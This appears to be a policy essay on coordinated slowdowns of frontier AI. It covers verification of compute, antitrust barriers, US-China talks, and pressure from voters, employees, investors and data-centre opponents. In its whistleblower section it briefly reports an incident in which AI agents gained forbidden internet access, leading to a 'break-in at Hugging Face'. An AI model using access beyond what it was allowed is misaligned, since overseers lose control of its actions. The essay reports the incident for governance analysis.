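Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the Trump administration's objection in September, arguing that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios. In the slowdown game, a player who is certain that the other will race should race too, because racing then yields 10 instead of nothing. So Bessent's argument is sound against an American pause that China does not join, but not against a proposal under which each country slows only while it can see the other slowing. To reject that proposal, he would also have to show that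 nobody could verify China's compliance well enough, which may be true.

### What a working agreement would need

Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. It also needs ways to measure progress and check that everyone complies. Some of these elements already exist.

| Part | What exists in December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
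| Measure of pace | Time horizons, capability indexes and companies' own figures | One measure that rivals accept and outsiders can check |
| Trigger | Thresholds that each company sets for itself | A shared threshold that obliges rivals to stop too |
| Verification | Voluntary visits, chip export records and a few technical methods | A register of chips, and inspection rights in several countries |
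| Restart | Companies' private decisions about their own pauses | Agreed conditions and an independent judge |

#### A measure of pace

The companies' most striking figures on how AI speeds up research are a poor basis for an agreement. Fortune reported that in mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every human workday. That figure measures effort rather than results, so the company could raise it by giving agents pointless work, or lower it by giving fewer agents harder tasks. Anthropic's engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company thought this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

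In its June proposal, OpenAI concedes that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, and asks CAISI, the US government's testing body, to develop them. Until CAISI does, an agreement would probably have to limit something outsiders can measure, such as the computing power a developer uses for training. Better training methods would still let models improve under such a limit, but the parties would know whether they were obeying it.

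#### A shared trigger

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and use the results to trigger pauses. When a model fails, its developer would pause certain research and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would then study the danger, add safeguards and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds. The companies could do this voluntarily, sign a contract, let a single auditor test all their models, or wait for a law to require it. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% thought developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

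Under a company's own framework, a developer that reports a dangerous result stops while its rivals continue, so it has a reason to test less rigorously or interpret the results leniently. If its rivals have to stop as well, it loses much less by reporting honestly. But the leader's test result would then halt companies that are behind just as they were catching up, and they would have reason to suspect the leader of failing a test on purpose. A single auditor that tested every developer's models could reduce that suspicion.

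#### Verification

Anthropic calls training runs "far easier to conceal than missile silos", and their inputs have many other uses. It also says that proving a rival has stopped is harder than noticing that it may be cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on inspections for their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but Anthropic thinks the necessary equipment and trust took decades to build.

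Inspectors could start with chips, because few companies make them and each sale leaves records. Those records would have to be nearly complete to catch a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the three state laws. By a rough calculation, such a run would take 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 100 days at 40% of their top speed. That is about 4% of the chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. An agreement that limited only much larger runs would be easier to enforce, because a run ten times as large would take about 290,000 chips over the same period.

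Electricity records and satellite images of cooling equipment could help inspectors find an undeclared data centre, because those 29,000 chips would draw around 40 megawatts with their cooling, as much as a town. But inspectors could not use them to tell whether a known data centre was training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Inspectors could find that out by checking the computation itself. The developer would record what its chips did, and the inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of the work to see if they got the same numbers. Mowshowitz cites MIRI research which found that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if the developer reports enough detail. This could expose a false record from a declared data centre but would not reveal a hidden one, so inspectors would need both kinds of check.

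Rivals who agreed to slow down would have to monitor more than big training runs. A company could obey a limit on those runs while thousands of its AI agents ran small experiments across many data centres, and save the discoveries for later.

No current arrangement comes close to what a pacing agreement would need. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic showed that a company can let outsiders examine sensitive work, but Anthropic could withdraw its cooperation at any time. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed early in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. A pacing agreement would require much deeper access, to unreleased models and the computers that train them.

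#### A way to restart

A pause with no clear end would attract few signatories, and those who joined would have more reason to cheat as it went on. If the pause had an expiry date, one company could end it by refusing to renew. If it continued until everyone agreed to restart, one company could hold back all the others. An independent panel would avoid both problems by lifting the pause once developers passed agreed safety tests, provided the parties trusted the panel.

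Restarting all at once could also be dangerous. If the world's supply of AI chips doubled during a year-long pause, developers would resume with twice the computing power and a year of untried ideas. Progress could then jump and undo much of the delay. Raising the limit in steps, with new tests after each, would make such a jump less likely.

### Antitrust law

American law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to those that reduce output. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for using technical cooperation with Daimler to agree not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that bidding against each other on price would endanger public safety.

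On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers will have to show an agreement, not just similar opinions. "Pacing the Frontier" is weak evidence for them because its signatories were petitioning the government, which antitrust law generally lets competitors do together.

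The framework that Bores and colleagues proposed would carry more antitrust risk. If companies negotiated a joint limit on their research, future plaintiffs would have an agreement to challenge, which the current plaintiffs may lack. A company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier", named antitrust as one of the difficulties of a slowdown.

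Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman argued that safety work need not wait for one. They disagree partly about what the companies would discuss. The companies already share some information about threats and testing methods, and OpenAI's June proposal asked only for more legal certainty about such exchanges. An agreement to delay models is much harder to defend, so Altman's view is more convincing for safety research than for slowing development.

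The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable, since companies could use private meetings to fix prices or keep out smaller competitors. But guidance has a serious limit, because customers can still sue even if the Justice Department promises not to.

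Congress could solve the antitrust problem by allowing developers to discuss only dangerous capabilities and the timing of training runs, with an official present and a public record of what they agreed. It could also impose the slowdown through a law binding all developers, which would remove most of the antitrust problem because they would not need an agreement with each other. That would fit OpenAI's view that governments should set the pace, but Congress has not yet passed any law on frontier AI.

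### Washington and Beijing

American law could bind American companies but not slow Chinese ones. The US and Chinese governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). On 20 September, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to serious AI incidents. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

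Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week but reached no formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The next day, however, both governments announced that they would set up the alert channel and hold talks on AI in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

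The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Before the meeting, he had expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a further agreement on minimum safety guardrails but gives no details. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

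None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. The alert channel cannot detect cheating, because it relies on each government to report its own incidents. It could still prevent a false alarm from ending a future agreement, since officials could ask the other side about a suspicious data centre before accusing it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported just before the Shenzhen meeting that the governments had not disclosed who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

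A real pacing agreement between the United States and China would have to settle who stays ahead. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. If both countries slowed equally, China would have to accept that gap. Washington would probably refuse a shared cap on capability, because China could catch up while American developers waited. The United States could offer access to better chips in return for inspections. But Bessent left chips out of the September talks, and the Commerce Department tightened export controls three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen.

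China's reluctance to let outsiders see model weights and training methods is another obstacle. Inspectors could perhaps repeat computations inside a Chinese data centre, on machines that never leave it, and report only whether the results matched. Neither government has publicly agreed to such an arrangement.

Before the summer's incidents, Chatham House expected serious international governance to emerge only after a crisis had made inaction worse than cooperation. The alert channel fits that forecast, since the United States proposed it two months after the break-in at Hugging Face. But the incident was mild, and it led only to a promise to discuss any future incident.

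The United Nations is unlikely to enforce a slowdown. Chatham House finds that the UN lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up with AI, and that spending cuts are making this worse. Dean Ball, who now works for OpenAI, thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with, because other countries would follow them.

Other countries would matter for verification, though. ChinaTalk estimates that more than a third of the computing power available to Chinese companies came from chips they rented abroad, so inspectors would need access to data centres outside the United States and China. The UN's scientific panel could also help define a common measure of progress, which governments might trust more if neither Washington nor Beijing had chosen it.

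## Pressure from voters, employees, investors and the public

Governments can postpone a pacing agreement until the next summit, and Congress a bill until the next session, because they lose little by waiting. People outside government and company management can give them more to lose. Voters can threaten politicians with defeat, employees can leave, customers and investors can take their money elsewhere, and a town can refuse land for a data centre. Any of them can also publish facts that officials and executives then have to respond to. But they can rarely write a binding rule themselves, so their influence depends on whether someone with that power is ready to act.

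### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed health and transport officials in Washington in the late 1970s to find out why governments suddenly take up ideas they have ignored for years. His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three largely separate processes. Events and statistics draw attention to a problem. Specialists draft and criticise solutions, often long before anyone wants them. Elections, new appointments and the public mood determine what politicians will support. A policy window opens when a crisis or a political change lets an advocate attach a finished proposal to a problem that politicians want to solve. It tends to close quickly, because attention moves on or officials have acted and feel they have dealt with the problem.

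The White House withdrew a May draft of President Trump's order on pre-release testing after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, urged him to reconsider, according to a Politico report cited in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026). In June Trump signed nearly the same text with a shorter review period. The problem had not changed, but the shorter review had apparently made the proposal politically acceptable.

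A bill drafted in advance matters most when time is short. Suppose an incident holds legislators' attention for four months, and writing a technically sound bill takes six. Supporters who start writing after the incident will finish two months too late, while those with a finished draft can spend all four months finding votes. In 2026, Governor Newsom of California ordered new AI safety plans about two months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. He already had text to draw on, because parts of the safety bill he had vetoed two years earlier were still available.

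In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had also already drafted a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which the Department of Energy would test advanced systems and developers would have to take part. Hawley said of the June order that he "would go farther". But the bill did not get the votes to pass, even after the break-in, so having a bill ready is not enough to make it law. A bill drafted in advance may also address the wrong danger, as a review before release would have done in this case.

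### What Americans think of AI

Most Americans want AI development to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll by the research centre AP-NORC in which 64% of adults, and 54% of Republicans, held that view. Only 8% thought development was too slow. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the same week, 47% chose slowing down from four positions on pace, and another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Independent safety standards had 86% support, even though the question mentioned that they might slow development.

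The wording of the question affects these figures but not the direction of opinion. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys that used random samples and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37% chose it, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. An Ipsos poll found a closer split, with 57% calling AI bad for society and 42% calling it good (*Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, ABC News, 2026).

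Half the people in the Ipsos poll said AI was good for them personally. That helps explain why customers have put less pressure on developers than voters have, since many people who dislike AI's effect on society do not want to stop using it.

The public also seems less worried about China than US politicians are. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, which is the Trump administration's main argument against a slowdown.

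Public concern about AI predates the summer's incidents. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share of adults who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and was still 52% in June 2026. The incidents barely changed answers to a similar question. In March, 55% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53% did. Because public concern has stayed level for three years, it cannot by itself explain why Washington became more interested in AI safety in the autumn of 2026.

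### How much voters care

Politicians can safely ignore an opinion that does not affect anyone's vote. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

Later polls found more interest, partly because the question was less demanding. The October figures below come from EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), and the staff figures from Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a survey of senior congressional aides.

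| People surveyed | Question | AI or data centres | A higher-ranked issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior congressional staff, April | Voters' top three issues | 6% | Cost of living, 93% |
| Registered voters, May–June | Own top two issues | 6% | Not reported |
| Adults, October | Among the most important issues for their vote | 35% | Economy, 85% |
| Registered voters, October | Extremely important to their vote | 30% (data centres only) | Iran, 47% |

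People could name many issues in the October polls, so the rise from 6% to 35% does not mean that AI became six times as important. On election day, about four in ten voters chose the economy as the country's most important issue and three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Voters also did not give Congress a clear instruction on AI for the new session. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) found that lowering the cost of living and ending the Iran war overshadowed most other priorities.

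A less prominent issue can still decide a close race, particularly when candidates can connect it to household bills. In Pennsylvania, the Democratic candidate Paige Cognetti ran an advert about big companies that had "left us with their mess to clean up". *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (Garekar, 2026) links the advert to anger over data centres. But AI gives neither party a clear advantage. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. A party that acts on AI therefore cannot count on much reward from voters, and election spending by AI companies' allies gives politicians a reason to hesitate.

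### The superintelligence ban

The strongest demand to reach Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to a November article in Reason magazine, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Newsweek reported that Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in an early December speech and again urged a ban.

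The bill has not become law, and there is no evidence that it has changed what developers do. It could still help a milder measure pass. Kingdon observed that advocates often spend years getting officials used to an idea, and that a failed proposal can make a related one seem more ordinary. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress, which Democrats will control. That ban would be closer to what the companies' employees asked for in July, although they wanted the ability to pace automated research, not a ban on it.

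Other lawmakers had also become more open to regulation, but McDaniel (2026) warned in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that action might not come quickly. This warning proved correct later that month, when the Senate bills were blocked.

### President Trump's change of tone

On 14 September Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 29 September he signed the White House safety accord with the leading companies, and on 4 October he announced an AI task force. In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Despite this shift, on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

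Public pressure is a plausible cause of the change, but the evidence is only partial. Two thirds of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI shortly before an election. However, Quinnipiac published its September results the day after the accord, and AP-NORC published its own four days after Trump announced the task force. Earlier public polls had also been negative, and the White House may have had private polling that showed the same thing. Other factors may also have contributed. Trump had just met the companies' leaders, who wanted a voluntary arrangement, and his officials had spent the summer dealing with dangerous models.

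Trump's change of tone, whatever its cause, has so far produced deadlines for safety teams and auditors. These may improve developers' procedures, but there is no public evidence that the change led any company to train a model differently.

### Employees and whistleblowers

Frontier developers depend on a small number of researchers whom rivals would hire, so their employees have unusual power. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which the company's AI helped the US military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. This is strong evidence that employees changed what Google built, because the company gave up a customer it had wanted. The effect on AI as a whole was much smaller, since the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors and Google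 dropped the weapons ban in February 2025.

Employee pressure can also work against restraint. When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The board had the legal authority to overrule management in the public interest, but it could not run the company without staff. Employees also stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares, which Altman's removal had put at risk.

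In 2026 the threat of staff departures may have helped persuade OpenAI to pause training after the break-in. Axios quotes Dan Shipper, who runs the AI company Every, on "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers who had learned that the problem was older and more widespread than they first thought. But OpenAI might have paused because of the break-in even without pressure from staff.

Employees can also tell outsiders what they know. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI made departing staff promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI abandoned the terms within days and apologised, which is good evidence that the disclosure caused the change. The disclosure affected who could speak about OpenAI's models, but it did not change how the models worked.

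The law protects some of these disclosures. California's SB 53 covers employees who work on the risk of critical incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. In the EU, general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. A US federal whistleblower bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 has not passed.

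The Hugging Face case shows a serious gap in California's whistleblower protection. To be protected, an employee who told the state attorney general in May about the agents' forbidden internet access would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the access created a catastrophic risk or broke the law. The state later judged even the break-in too minor for SB 53's reporting rule, so the employee could not have been confident of protection. Early warnings like this are the most useful because there is still time to act on them. A better law would protect good-faith reports of serious loss of control, even if no one had been hurt, and cover contractors and staff outside the safety teams.

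### Anthropic's share offering

Selling shares to the public forces a company to disclose more. In the United States, it must file a registration statement that describes the main risks to the business. Investors who buy the shares can sue if the document misstates or omits something important, and the company generally cannot defend itself by showing it was careful. Executives therefore have more reason to be accurate in the filing than in a blog post.

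This duty to investors, as well as METR's review, may have helped prompt Anthropic to admit in its November filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. The admission did not require the company to slow down. A warning in a filing also protects the company, because investors cannot later claim that it hid the danger.

On 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web. It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 names within a week.

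Anthropic answers this kind of criticism with the argument about competition that it made when it dropped those commitments. The critics can fairly respond that any company in the race could use the same argument, and that it sets no point at which Anthropic would stop. Both sides could agree on a more useful test, such as whether Anthropic will publish the evidence it removed from METR's assessment.

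The signatures are hard to interpret as a demand because the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. The accelerationists may have signed because they thought Anthropic's warnings were hypocritical, and they would not want the company to respond by slowing down. So far, there is no public evidence that the statement changed how Anthropic develops its models.

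Investors worried by such criticism could make it more expensive for a company to raise money, but probably not by much. If a company worth $1 trillion sells 5% of its shares and worried investors push the price down by 4%, it raises $48 billion instead of $50 billion. If a long pause would lose it more than $2 billion in business, it would still be better off financially carrying on. Many investors will also press companies to be less cautious. Axios cites a report in The Information that some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tone down his warnings, although another investor found those warnings credible.

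### Opposition to data centres

Local opposition has visibly stopped more projects than any other form of pressure. A data centre usually needs planning permission and a grid connection, and a county board can often refuse the permission by a simple majority. A few hundred residents at a public meeting may be enough to persuade the board to do so.

Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks these disputes, estimated that opposition blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. It counted $98 billion blocked or delayed in the following three months. In September 2025 Google withdrew a proposal in Indianapolis shortly before the council was due to vote, and a month later Microsoft gave up a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected.

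Opposition has grown since then. In March 2026, Quinnipiac found that 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). By September the figure was 72%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found only 49% opposed early in the year, but 30% of its respondents were neutral, which again shows how much poll results depend on the answers offered.

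There is strong evidence that this opposition changed where companies build. Its effect on AI development is much less certain, because a company that loses one site can look for another. Microsoft said it would look for a different site in the same area. If a developer's computing power doubles every year and local opposition leaves it with a tenth less than planned, it will reach its planned level about eight weeks late. That is under a third of the time AI's time horizon takes to double at METR's long-run rate.

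Most opponents of data centres are not trying to slow frontier AI. Their main reasons, according to The Star, are electricity costs, water use and noise. Concern about AI's environmental impact has also grown, with 53% of Americans highly concerned, up from 41% a year earlier (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026, *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*). Companies can address such complaints without changing their models. Support for statewide bans on new data centres weakens when companies promise to pay the related electricity costs and reduce the local damage (Chalfant, 2026, *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*).

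### How pressure fails

Those promises would be a real gain for people who live near a data centre, but only a symbolic one for anyone who joined the protest because they feared extinction or unemployment. Companies and governments have an incentive to offer the smallest concession that ends the pressure, which is often a committee, a pledge or a new set of principles. Campaigners can guard against this by saying in advance what they would count as success, in terms that outsiders can check, such as "independent auditors must publish their findings by June" rather than "take safety seriously".

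Public attention to AI also fades. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer announced such a pause, and the letter included no draft law or means of verification that a government could adopt. Pew's figures show that public concern stayed high afterwards, but the sense that someone had to act immediately faded. A permanent organisation, a deadline or a legal duty to report can bring the subject back to attention when it is no longer in the news.

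Pressure can be effective but badly targeted. A town that blocks a data centre affects ordinary cloud services as well as the training of frontier models, and the project may move somewhere with weaker rules. Campaigns against a single developer have a similar problem. If customers and researchers leave a company that publishes its risk assessments for one that does not, other companies will learn to publish less. Critics therefore do better to demand the same conduct from every frontier developer, even when one is easier to embarrass than the rest.

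Public pressure can succeed and still cause trouble if legislators write the rule too quickly. In 1991, after a series of attacks, Britain passed the Dangerous Dogs Act in about two months. It banned dogs by type, and owners and prosecutors then spent years arguing in court over which dogs belonged to a banned type. The Sanders–Casar bill could have the same problem. Reason argued that the bill's list of precursor traits would criminalise AI systems already in use. This danger is part of the case for drafting rules before an incident, when experts have time to find the mistakes.

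### Whether the pressure represents anyone

The people who sign open letters, the engineers who threaten to resign and the residents who attend planning meetings are unelected. They have more time, money or access than most people, and their interests may differ from the public's, as the employees' defence of Altman suggests. Polls only partly solve this problem, because a person who tells Quinnipiac that companies should slow down has not had to consider which medical advances might be delayed, or whether Chinese developers would slow down too. American polls also leave out everyone else the technology will affect.

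These are good reasons not to let pressure groups write the rules, but weaker reasons to ignore them, because the existing decisions are hardly more representative. A handful of executives choose how fast frontier AI develops, and Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in them. Random-sample surveys also show that people in both parties agree with the campaigners on the general direction, though not on every remedy. In Kingdon's terms, outsiders can legitimately insist that elected officials take up a problem, and those officials can then weigh the costs that a poll question leaves out.

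The objection is stronger against groups that can stop something on their own. A county board that refuses a data centre answers to local voters, who bear the noise and the higher bills, so it has a good claim to decide about land but a much weaker claim to decide how fast the world should develop AI. Researchers who refuse to build a weapon are exercising a right that any worker has, but those who overturn a company board's decision by threatening to leave are taking over the board's role.
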